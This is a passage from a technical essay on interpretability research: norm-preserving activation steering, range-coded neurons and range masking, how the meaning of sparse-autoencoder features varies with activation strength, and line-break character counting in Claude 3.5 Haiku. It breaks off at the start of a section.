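Here $r$ is the activation vector's original length, $s$ is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and $v$ is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to $s$. $\gamma$ is the cosine between the steered vector and $s$, and $\beta$ scales the length. Ordinary additive steering changes both the cosine and the length at once, by amounts that differ from token to token. The experiments compared six variants, each applied at every token position about three quarters of the way through the model.

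| Variant | Keeps the original length | Gives every token the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | no | no |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | yes | no |
| Add an amount chosen separately for each token | no | yes |
| Turn each token to a chosen cosine | yes | yes |
| Turn each token by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| Turn to a chosen cosine, then scale the length by $\beta$ | no, unless $\beta = 1$ | yes |

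Rotating each token's activation vector to a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with the concept direction keeps the vector's length. Adding enough of the concept direction to reach the same cosine gives the same final direction, so the results differ only in length. If the vector starts perpendicular to the concept direction, addition makes it $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times as long, which is 1.15 times at a cosine of 0.5 and 1.40 times at 0.7. Both methods had similar effects on the concept, but at high cosines, keeping the original length did much more harm to the text and to the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

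The experiments with $\beta$ isolate this effect. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the quality of the model's predictions on Wikipedia passages by *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering.

| Cosine $\gamma$ | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 1.0$ | $\beta = 1.1$ | $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
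| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a given cosine, changing $\beta$ shifted the scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity by at most 2.5 percentage points on average. It changed perplexity greatly only under strong steering. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the vector by 20 per cent cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 but left it more than 80 times its normal value. At 0.3, where the model still predicts text fairly well, changing the length had almost no effect on perplexity.

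Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with the $1/c$ argument, because the next layer receives the same normalised vector whatever $\beta$ is. Setting $\beta$ to 1.2 has the same effect as dividing the contributions of all remaining layers by 1.2. A simpler explanation is that those layers work poorly on a vector turned so far from its usual direction, and that lengthening the vector limits the damage. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this, but one could by leaving the vector's length unchanged and scaling the later layers' contributions directly.

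A second comparison in the study is harder to explain. Restoring the original length after adding a fixed vector also changes only the length, but it hardly affected perplexity. Rotating every token's vector by a fixed angle keeps the length too, but led to much higher perplexity under strong steering. The difference may come from the first token of a text, whose vector is far longer than the others in Llama and Qwen. Adding a fixed vector barely rotates it, while methods that set an angle or cosine rotate it as much as any other. Those methods would do more harm if the model relies on the first token's usual direction. If this explanation is right, length matters because it determines how far a given addition rotates each token's vector.

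### Length and projection

Length does carry some information about what a model is doing. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, show that if feature directions are nearly perpendicular and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector well, then

$$\|h\|^2 \approx \sum_i x_i^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$. Length therefore measures total activity. In four Qwen and Llama models, its correlation across layers with features linked to step-by-step reasoning was between 0.84 and 0.88. Both quantities rise in late layers, so depth alone could produce much of that correlation. A comparison within one layer is more convincing: at layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, vectors were consistently longer when the model reasoned before answering than when it answered directly.

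The length of an activation vector does not identify which features are active. The vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) all have length 5, whatever their two entries represent. A range code depends instead on the vector's projection onto one direction.

Normalisation permits a range code along a single direction. Suppose the first entry of a vector is a position on a range-coded axis and the second stands for everything else. RMSNorm turns (1, 10) into about (0.14, 1.41), and tripling the whole vector to (3, 30) does not change the result. Raising only the first entry to 3 gives (3, 10), which normalises to about (0.41, 1.35), so a neuron with a threshold of 0.3 can distinguish position 1 from position 3. Evidence that rescaling a whole vector leaves its concepts intact is therefore not evidence against range codes along single directions.

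Normalisation makes a range code depend on the rest of the vector. If the rest of the vector shrinks from length 10 to length 5, a position of 1 gives the next layer the same input that a position of 2 gave before. Either the intervals must be far enough apart to tolerate such changes, or the network needs a large, steady value as a reference for positions. Nanda mentioned that some GPT-2 models seem to have a direction with a very large value, which might preserve information about scale in this way. Without such a reference, closely spaced intervals would be more practical in Llama and Qwen, where vector lengths at the last prompt token vary by less than a tenth, than in Gemma, where they vary by about half.

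## Language-model neurons whose meaning changes with range

The puzzle classifier keeps two subjects on one axis, probably because its makers trained it to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) argues that ordinary language models do something similar. It finds that single neurons respond to several concepts (they are *polysemantic*), but that a neuron's value tends to stay within a different interval for each concept. The paper's method, NeuronLens, removes a concept by changing a neuron only when its value falls in that concept's interval.

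### Humps in a single coordinate

Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector that a layer outputs. In a transformer, this is one coordinate of the residual stream, and its value is the vector's projection on one axis. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) instead uses "neuron" to mean a unit inside an MLP.

An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so each unit's own value matters. Llama applies no such function to the individual coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotated every activation vector and adjusted the weight matrices to match, the model would produce the same outputs, because rotation does not change the length that RMSNorm divides by. But the coordinates would have different values and ranges. The axes are therefore close to arbitrary, though the training method may favour some over others.

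The group studied Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and two encoder models, BERT and DistilBERT, which process text in both directions instead of predicting the next token. They used five sets of labelled texts and treated each label as a concept. In AG-News, for example, each news story is labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Llama's prompt contained a few labelled examples followed by a new text to label. The group kept 2,000 texts per label that Llama had labelled correctly, and recorded its activation vector late in the network, at the token where it was about to output the label.

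When plotted separately for each label, each coordinate's values formed roughly Gaussian humps with different means. In Llama, the humps were symmetric on average, and their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, averaged between 3.2 and 4.0 depending on the dataset, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

The humps overlap more than the abstract's phrase "minimal overlap" suggests. For Llama on AG-News, only 18 per cent of comparisons between two labels showed an overlap below a quarter, and 56 per cent showed one above a half. BERT's humps overlapped less, with 52 per cent of comparisons on the same dataset below a quarter.

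A linear code would also produce humps like these, because each of its coordinates is a sum of many small, independent contributions, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. The different means are also to be expected, because the model was about to name a label, and its activation vector had to differ between labels for it to name the right one.

### Coordinate 1525

The main example in Haider and colleagues' paper is coordinate 1525 in Llama. They computed its range for Sci/Tech and looked at stories from the bottom, middle and top of that range.

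| Position in the Sci/Tech range | Stories | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Lower edge | Gene-altered mice that run like marathon racers; soldiers voting by email; a record-breaking IBM supercomputer | World and Sports |
| Mean | Three stories about microprocessors | Sci/Tech |
| Upper edge | A price plan for Wi-Fi; a phone company's shares; a messaging service for companies | Business |

In coordinate 2587 the order is different, with World and Sports at the bottom, Business in the middle and Sci/Tech at the top.

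The group gave Gemini Pro, a Google language model, the stories, the list of labels and each story's position in the range, and Gemini Pro produced the themes. All nine stories could be classed as science or technology news, and the link to sport is the word "marathon" in a story about mice. The stories at the top have more to do with commerce, but that would also be expected if the coordinate added up a contribution from Sci/Tech and a larger one from Business, because a technology story with some business in it should then land above a pure technology story. In the puzzle classifier, by contrast, a text that moves from "neither" to "food" passes through "country", which is not a blend of the two.

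### Editing only inside the range

For coordinate $j$ and concept $c$, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate's value over the training texts with that label. The concept's range is

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma].$$

The group set $\tau = 2.5$, which covers nearly 99 per cent of a Gaussian. *Range masking* sets the coordinate to zero only if its value lies in the range. *Full masking*, the method they compare it with, sets the coordinate to zero whatever its value.

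Both methods edit only the coordinates with the largest average absolute value on the concept's texts (the top 30 per cent in Llama, and the top 50 per cent in GPT-2 and BERT). Haider and colleagues also use this ranking to identify polysemantic neurons, which they define as those near the top for more than one label. By that definition, a coordinate that is −8 on every text would count as polysemantic, though it would carry no information about any label.

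The table gives the results for Llama, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text is 7.0 without any edit. A perfect edit would reduce accuracy only on the target label.

| Dataset | Masking | Fall in accuracy on the target | Fall in accuracy on other labels | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | full | 0.934 | 0.660 | 12.8 |
| AG-News | range | 0.935 | 0.484 | 8.0 |
| Emotions | full | 0.795 | 0.696 | 11.6 |
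| Emotions | range | 0.797 | 0.594 | 8.1 |
| DBPedia-14 | full | 0.992 | 0.912 | 12.2 |
| DBPedia-14 | range | 0.986 | 0.663 | 7.9 |

Range masking did better than full masking on all three datasets, but it can still reduce accuracy on labels it doesn't target. On AG-News, it cut accuracy on the other three labels from 100 per cent to about 52 per cent. The drop on the other AG-News labels was smaller in GPT-2, at 0.063 compared with 0.155 for full masking. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other labels.

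Range masking had a larger advantage for some narrower concepts. When the group erased the full stop from Llama's predictions of punctuation, accuracy on question marks and exclamation marks fell by 0.14 with range masking and by 0.55 with full masking. But range masking also erased the full stop less thoroughly, lowering accuracy on it by 0.66, compared with 0.83 for full masking.

### Three directions that look like three ranges

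These results do not require a range code. Suppose a model has three coordinates and represents three concepts by perpendicular directions of length one:

$$v_{\text{sports}} = \tfrac{1}{7}(2, 3, 6), \quad v_{\text{tech}} = \tfrac{1}{7}(3, -6, 2), \quad v_{\text{business}} = \tfrac{1}{7}(6, 2, -3).$$

The activation vector for a text about one subject is that subject's direction times a strength, which follows a Gaussian distribution across texts with mean 14 and standard deviation 1. In this perfectly linear code, strength represents only intensity, and a weighted sum recovers each concept without interference from the others.

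| Concept | Typical vector | First coordinate: mean | First coordinate: standard deviation | Range at $\tau = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | (4, 6, 12) | 4 | 0.29 | 3.3 to 4.7 |
| Technology | (6, −12, 4) | 6 | 0.43 | 4.9 to 7.1 |
| Business | (12, 4, −6) | 12 | 0.86 | 9.9 to 14.1 |

The first coordinate has three non-overlapping Gaussian humps, in the same order as in coordinate 1525. The humps arise only because the three directions have different components on that axis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that rotating perpendicular feature directions can make neurons polysemantic.

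The example also reproduces the advantage of range masking. Suppose we try to erase technology by editing the first coordinate. Full masking turns the typical business vector into (0, 4, −6), which cuts its business strength from 14 to 3.7, while range masking leaves almost all business and sports texts unchanged. Both methods reduce the technology strength of a typical technology text from 14 to 11.4. Range masking is therefore more selective here even though the code has no ranges. So we can't infer which kind of code Llama uses from the selectivity that Haider and colleagues found in it.

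Ranges can misclassify a faint text. For example, a business text of strength 7 has the vector (6, 2, −3). Its first coordinate is at the centre of the technology range, so range masking would edit it as a technology text. A later layer that reads directions would still identify it correctly, because the weighted sum for technology is 0 on this vector and the one for business is 7.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, saw a similar pattern in the image classifier ResNet-50 and interpreted it linearly. One neuron activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. They describe this neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, with large weights for things like snowmobiles and skis. A weighted sum can explain why different images dominate at different values without giving each interval a separate meaning. Like Haider and colleagues,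 they think researchers should look beyond a neuron's highest values. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of its effect on the network's output.

### How much comes from editing less

On texts about the target concept, the two kinds of masking make almost the same edits, since nearly 99 per cent of the values lie in the range. On other texts, range masking changes fewer values. If the values for two concepts form equally wide bell curves with means one standard deviation apart, the target's range still contains 93 per cent of the other concept's values. At two standard deviations it contains 69 per cent, and at three 31 per cent. Values on ordinary Wikipedia text may fall outside the range even more often, because the group computed the ranges at the moment the model names a label. Any rule that left most of that text unedited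 would keep perplexity low, whether or not the ranges corresponded to concepts.

Haider and colleagues do not control for this. A good control would use randomly placed ranges that catch as many values as theirs, or would zero an equal number of randomly chosen coordinates in each text. They come closest when they vary $\tau$ on GPT-2. Raising $\tau$ from 0.3 to 2.4 reduced accuracy on the target from 90 to 61 per cent, but on the other AG-News labels only from 94.5 to 93.1 per cent. Raising it further to 4.5 hardly affected the target but reduced accuracy on the other labels to 88 per cent. Wider ranges therefore cause needless damage, but widening a range changes both how many values the method edits and which ones, so this test cannot separate the two effects.

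*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, suggests that much of the benefit of range masking comes from editing less. It compares range masking with full masking in Gemma-2-2B. On AG-News, accuracy on the other labels fell by 0.194 with range masking and 0.187 with full masking, so range masking did not protect them. But perplexity rose by only 1.0 with range masking, compared with 16.9 with full masking. The results were similar on the other four datasets. In Gemma, range masking was far better at preserving performance on general text than at separating one concept from another. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, it did protect the other AG-News labels a little, with accuracy falling by 0.130 instead of 0.171.

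The replacement value also matters. The main experiment used zero, but in another test on Llama, Haider and colleagues replaced each value with its coordinate's average on Wikipedia text. Averaged over the four AG-News labels, accuracy on the other labels fell by 0.38 with full replacement and 0.33 with range replacement. The gap was about 0.05, down from 0.18 in the main experiment. Perplexity still rose by more than 20 with full replacement and by less than 0.5 with range replacement. The two experiments had different baselines, so comparing them is only approximate.

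The follow-up also tested a subtler method, which estimates the probability that a value came from the target concept rather than from another one, and shrinks the value in proportion. On AG-News in Gemma, it reduced accuracy on the target by 0.356 and on the other labels by only 0.008. A coordinate's value therefore does contain useful information about the label. But this information can be linear. For two concepts A and B with equally wide Gaussian humps, and no reason to expect one more than the other, the logarithm of the odds that a value $x$ came from A is

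$$\log\frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu_A + \mu_B}{2}\right),$$

which is a straight line in $x$. A later layer could use this evidence by giving the coordinate a fixed weight.

### Comparisons with steering and sparse autoencoders

If the AG-News labels correspond to directions, additive steering should be able to remove them. In an appendix, Haider and colleagues subtracted twice the difference-of-means vector for each label at layer 14 of Llama and compared this with range masking of all coordinates at $\tau = 1$. The table shows how far accuracy fell.

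| Label to remove | Steering: target | Steering: other labels | Range masking: target | Range masking: other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.033 | 0.156 | 0.950 | 0.188 |
| Sports | 0.983 | 0.011 | 0.975 | 0.338 |
| Business | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.912 | 0.287 |
| Sci/Tech | 0.983 | 0.033 | 0.887 | 0.392 |

Steering removed Sports and Sci/Tech almost completely with very little harm to the other labels, which is good evidence that a fixed direction works for those two. Steering raised perplexity by 0.9 to 1.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for range masking.

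World does have a steering direction, although the group concluded from the earlier failure that it has no clear one. In a later experiment in the same appendix, they computed the steering vectors from the last token instead of averaging over the text. Steering then reduced accuracy on World by 0.938 and on the other labels by only 0.025, though it raised perplexity by 3.8.

They also combined the two methods by steering only the coordinates whose values lay in the target's range. Perplexity rose by 0.9 to 1.8, compared with 2.2 to 5.7 for ordinary steering with the same kind of vector. Restricting the edit to the ranges reduced the harm to the other labels when the target was World or Sports, but increased it when the target was Business or Sci/Tech. As in Gemma, the consistent benefit was to general text.

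Range masking also helped with the features of two sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. On DBPedia-14, which sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, masking whole features raised perplexity by 9.5 with the smaller autoencoder and 6.2 with the larger, while range masking raised it by 1.0 and 0.3. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 0.169 with whole-feature masking and 0.140 with range masking for the smaller autoencoder, and by 0.175 and 0.098 for the larger. These features may still mix several concepts, as Haider and colleagues infer, but a feature with one meaning could produce the same result if its values on ordinary text often fell outside the target's range. Distinguishing the two explanations requires examining what the feature responds to at each strength.

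### Telling a range code from a mixture

Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the full activation vector, as the puzzle's solvers did, is a sensible first check. For the Gemma experiments, the linear half of that comparison can be inferred from the model's output. Fereidouni and colleagues edited the vector just before the output layer, which normalises it and computes a weighted sum for each possible next token. If Gemma gives the right label, comparing weighted sums must be enough to read that label from the vector. Gemma could also hold a range-coded copy of the same information, but its output does not depend on one.

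A more direct test is to change one coordinate across all its ranges, hold the rest of the vector fixed, and watch the output. The choice of output measure matters. Suppose three labels have humps at 1, 3 and 5 on a coordinate $x$, and the output layer gives them these scores:

$$s_1 = x - 0.5, \qquad s_2 = 3x - 4.5, \qquad s_3 = 5x - 12.5.$$

The first label has the highest score when $x$ is below 2, the second between 2 and 4, and the third above 4. The probability of the second label rises and then falls, just as it would with a range code, even though every score is linear in $x$. As $x$ grows, the difference $s_2 - s_1 = 2x - 4$ only rises, and $s_2 - s_3 = 8 - 2x$ only falls. In the puzzle classifier, by contrast, a push along the food axis should make the score for "country" rise and then fall relative to the fixed alternative of "no country".

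The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a small experiment of this kind, in which adding between 0.25 and 2 to one neuron's value consistently favoured "Austin" over "the" as the next word. A neuron coding a single quantity would behave this way over this interval, but a test for a range code must also cover the neighbouring intervals. The neuron's value should also stay within the range that occurs in ordinary text, because normalisation alone could make the response nonlinear once one coordinate is very large.

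## Sparse-autoencoder features at weak and strong activation

There is no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to have one meaning. Sparse-autoencoder features are better candidates, because training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation vector from only a few of them, and many seem to match one concept. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a small value of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature represents the same concept as a large one, but to a lesser degree. Masking only a range of such a feature's values did less damage than masking the whole feature, but this could also happen if the feature had one meaning throughout its range. To find out whether the meaning changes, researchers have to check what a feature responds to at each activation strength.

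### Sampling across the range

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which its value is highest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), for example, illustrates each feature with passages from its top 20 texts, though it also links to a larger random sample. If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, the top 20 are 0.2 per cent of the cases, all from the top of the range. In the puzzle classifier, the texts furthest along the food axis all mention a food and no country, so a reader who saw only those would call the axis "food" and miss that it also encodes countries.

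The remedy is to divide the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into, say, ten equal intervals and draw the same number of random examples from each. A plain random sample works less well because most non-zero activations are small, so nearly all the examples would come from the lowest interval.

Equal samples from each activation strength don't show how common each strength is, so the results need weighting. Weighting by the number of activations gives the weak ones most of the weight. The alternative is to multiply each value by its frequency, which gives its contribution to the feature's average activation. If a feature has the value 1 on 90 tokens and 10 on another 10, the weak activations are 90 per cent of the cases but only 47 per cent of the total activation.

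Both techniques come from work on vision models. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at one orientation. Many of the images that excited it most were clocks, so it could have been mistaken for a clock detector. Nick Cammarata divided the range of the neuron's pre-ReLU values into intervals, took equal numbers of images from each, and sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the values. The neuron responded most strongly to clear curves and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative values from curves turned by more than 45 degrees. The meaning changed gradually along the whole range, as expected if the neuron measures how well an image matches one curve. When weighted by value, clear and imperfect curves made up 55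 per cent of the neuron's average, even though strong responses were rare.

The second precedent is a neuron for Donald Trump in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports finding this neuron and that it also fires, more weakly, for Mike Pence, which helps to represent him. Most people have no neuron of their own in CLIP, which represents them by combinations of neurons, known as a population code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, the Trump neuron also reacts weakly to Steve Bannon, so a weak value is not enough to identify Pence.

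The contributor notes to the CLIP article also mention that neurons sometimes show "a distinct regime change between medium and strong activations". This would fit either a range code or a graded response that rises steeply beyond some point.

### Specificity at different strengths

*Specificity* is the probability that a concept is present given that its feature is active. Anthropic measured it in 2023 for a feature that responds to Arabic script in a one-layer transformer. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent where the feature was barely active to 98 per cent where its value was above 5. Even 25 per cent is nearly 200 times the base rate, so weak activation is still substantial evidence that a text is Arabic.

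Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and picked four features with straightforward interpretations. Claude 3 Opus scored about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text that activates it). Strong activations all fitted the proposed meaning well, but weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A transit infrastructure feature, which responded strongly to trains and tunnels, responded weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

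A low score at weak activation shows only that the label fits those examples badly. The activations could be random noise, or they could have a second, definite meaning. To find out which, someone would have to read the weak examples without the label in mind and check whether they share a different theme.

Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about the weakest activations because they had found that rounding small values to zero improved specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error. But the added error would be small whatever those values meant, because it grows with the square of what is missing. If features do not overlap, dropping a value of 10 adds 100 times as much squared error as dropping a value of 1. A range code could therefore keep important information in the low interval, and the autoencoder would hardly be penalised for losing it.

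### Silence where a concept is present

*Sensitivity* is the probability that a feature is active given that its concept is present. In a follow-up to the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic had a newer Claude model search 160,000 short passages for the concepts behind the four features, and found enough good examples for three. In most of the passages that the model rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance, the matching feature was not active on any token. The brain sciences feature, for instance, was inactive on a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue. Other features often picked up part of what the matching feature missed, such as one that tended to fire close to the word "brain".

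*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this on a larger scale in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts. The quality of the new texts did not explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, called 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated the feature.

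Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionary (the autoencoder's full list of features) grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is *absorption*, in which a general feature such as "maths" does not activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. A text entirely about maths can therefore have a low "maths" value. Tian and colleagues counted only whether a feature was active and left its strength to future work.

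### A replication on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) took the main tests run on Claude 3 Sonnet and repeated them on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer. A coffee feature in layer 18 behaved much as expected. Its average and maximum activations rose steadily across four groups of sentences, which were about physics, bistros, a macchiato and a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, in that order. Adding the feature at strength 2 changed the favourite drink in the model's output from a margarita to coffee.

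Other features fitted their labels poorly, even at strong activation. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the group pushed it strongly in the negative direction, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to exposure in photography. An automated system had written these labels from example texts. If the system misidentifies what triggers a feature, the feature can seem to change its meaning at weak activation when only the label is wrong.

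The group also found features with very unusual activation patterns. Some were active on more than 90 per cent of tokens, including one labelled "climate change" that was active on 97 per cent. Others had values of 100 to 245 on the special marker that opens every text, sometimes orders of magnitude above their values on ordinary words. Interval sampling fails for such a feature. If it reaches 100 on the marker but at most 5 on ordinary words, every ordinary word falls in the first of ten equal intervals. Setting the feature to "half its maximum" would set it to ten times its highest value on an ordinary word. The maximum should therefore exclude special tokens.

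These huge values may also affect which features an autoencoder learns. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a few of them can place up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction. Each training run divides that direction among features differently. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. Removing the direction before training made the top features far more repeatable. When features represent part of such a direction, their activation strength may depend more on the training run than on the text.

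Steering was sensitive to strength in ways that labels did not predict.

| Feature | Strength | Start of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | baseball |
| Tennis | 1 | soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 0 | a margarita |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 and 8 | hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 0 | hummingbird |
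| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

At a strength of 8, the coffee-and-health feature also began to damage the grammar. Ronge and colleagues offer these results as examples of fragility and do not propose a range code. Each result is one short continuation generated with a fixed random seed, so a small shift in probability can change the first word. They measure strength as a multiple of the feature's vector and do not relate it to the tennis feature's values on ordinary text, so it is unclear whether a strength of 1 is weak, typical or extreme.

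### Features that are active almost everywhere

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many features active on most tokens reflect something in the model, even though they look like a failure of the method. They studied features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the subspace these features occupied and trained a new autoencoder on the rest, almost no such features appeared. Some of the original features tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Their weak values are as meaningful as their strong ones, since both indicate a distance.

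Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's value cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to cover both sides of one line. On the idealised axis of a range code like the puzzle classifier's, an autoencoder would probably learn one feature for the positive side and one for the negative. The positive feature would activate weakly on texts that mention a food and a country, and strongly on texts that mention only a food. Splitting the line at zero would separate food from no food, but each half would still contain two bands.

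The meaning of some pairs depended on the surrounding text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along this pair and asked a language model to judge which side the output resembled. The answer was unclear in 4 per cent of cases when the judge compared the output with examples from the same document, and in 71 per cent when the examples came from other documents. Researchers using interval sampling could mistake this dependence on context for a change in meaning with activation strength, because their weak and strong examples usually come from different documents. Comparing weak and strong activations within one document would help avoid this error.

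### Four explanations for a change in meaning

Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and 2 on texts about cable cars. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why texts that activate a feature weakly match its label only loosely. For example, activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or the label may be slightly wrong. If the label is right and the pattern is real, four explanations remain.

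The first is graded similarity. Cable cars, like the bridge, are famous San Francisco sights, and the feature measures that resemblance. This is ordinary intensity, as with the curve detector.

Interference can occur even between features for dissimilar concepts. If the directions for the bridge and for cable cars have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a text that represents cable cars at strength 10 has a projection of 2 on the bridge direction. The bridge feature then activates even though the text doesn't mention the bridge.

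A small dictionary may also have too few features to give each subject its own, so one broad feature covers both. Its direction then lies between the directions for the two subjects, closer to the one for the bridge. Or the model may use a true range code, storing "cable car" as a value of 2 along this direction.

| Explanation | When the dictionary grows | When the feature is set to 2 in a neutral text |
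|---|---|---|
| Graded similarity | Weak responses to related subjects remain, or pass gradually to finer features | A little more about the bridge and similar sights |
| Interference | Weak responses fade, and the feature's direction stays much the same | A little more about the bridge, and almost nothing about cable cars |
| Broad feature | Two features with new directions replace it | A little more about both, in the same ratio as at 10 |
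| Range code | No feature responds to cable cars alone | Cable cars, which disappear again at 10 |

If interference explains the weak activations, setting the feature to 2 adds a vector of length 2 along the bridge direction. Its projection on the cable-car direction is only 0.4, compared with 10 in a real text about cable cars, so the weak examples would not predict the effect of weak steering. A broad feature that mostly represents the bridge would give a similar result, so this test distinguishes a range code from the other explanations better than it distinguishes them from each other.

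A larger dictionary cannot easily separate the two subjects in a range code because both lie along one direction. A feature that reads only this direction and is active at 2 is also active at 10. A second feature with a higher threshold could be active only for the bridge, but no feature of this kind could be active only for the cable cars. Training is also unlikely to add the second feature, since a single feature can already reproduce every position on the line.

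Some features split as dictionaries grow. Ronge and colleagues cite a San Francisco feature from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet that became two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest, as one would expect of a broad feature. But splitting doesn't prove that the new features represent separate concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows how a larger dictionary may cover one continuous variable with many features instead of finding rarer ones. The new features can also be hard to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words to suit each of five coffee features in one layer, but the intended feature responded most strongly on only two of the lists. The disappearance of a feature's weak responses is also ambiguous, because absorption can stop the feature from activating on texts that contain its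 concept.

Researchers have studied intermediate values much less. When Templeton and colleagues set features, they used 3, 5 or 10 times the natural maximum, or large negative values that the feature never takes. Their results show that strong steering has the expected effect, such as making the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but cannot show whether a feature has a different meaning at a fifth of its maximum. In the one-layer model, Anthropic found that the Arabic feature helped to predict Arabic both at high values and at about half those values. This is some evidence for a single meaning, but that model had no later layers that could have processed the two intervals differently.

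No feature in these studies has turned out to be a range code. A 2024 forum post described one as an April Fools' joke. Its values were all exactly 0, 0.2, 1 or 2, and they spelled out a message in Morse code.

The tennis feature comes closest to the predicted pattern, since soccer appears at a strength of 1 and tennis replaces it at 2. But scores that are linear in strength can produce the same sequence, as they did for the three labels with humps at 1, 3 and 5. Comparing the scores for soccer and baseball at each strength would distinguish the two cases. If the scores are linear, soccer's score keeps rising relative to baseball's even after tennis scores higher than both. Under a range code, it would start to fall relative to baseball's. Interval sampling could also check whether ordinary texts about soccer give the tennis feature weak values, as a range code would require.

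## How a language model counts characters in a line

Some language-model features rise and then fall in value as a quantity grows. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a family of these features in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, decides where to break a line of text. An intermediate value of one feature can correspond to either of two line lengths, but the features together determine the length well.

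### The task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where these lines break, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit. Its input consists of tokens rather than characters, and does not explicitly give the length of a token or the maximum width of a line. The model has to work out the number of characters since the last newline (the *character count*), the width of the earlier lines, and the length of the next word.

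The study's main example is a passage with lines of at most about 50 characters. The last line so far ends with "also called" and is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but it needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so Claude predicts a newline. If the passage is changed so that the next word should be "tin", which would fit, Claude predicts that word instead. For larger tests, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and put them back at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude adapted to every width by the third line.

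### Ten features or one curve

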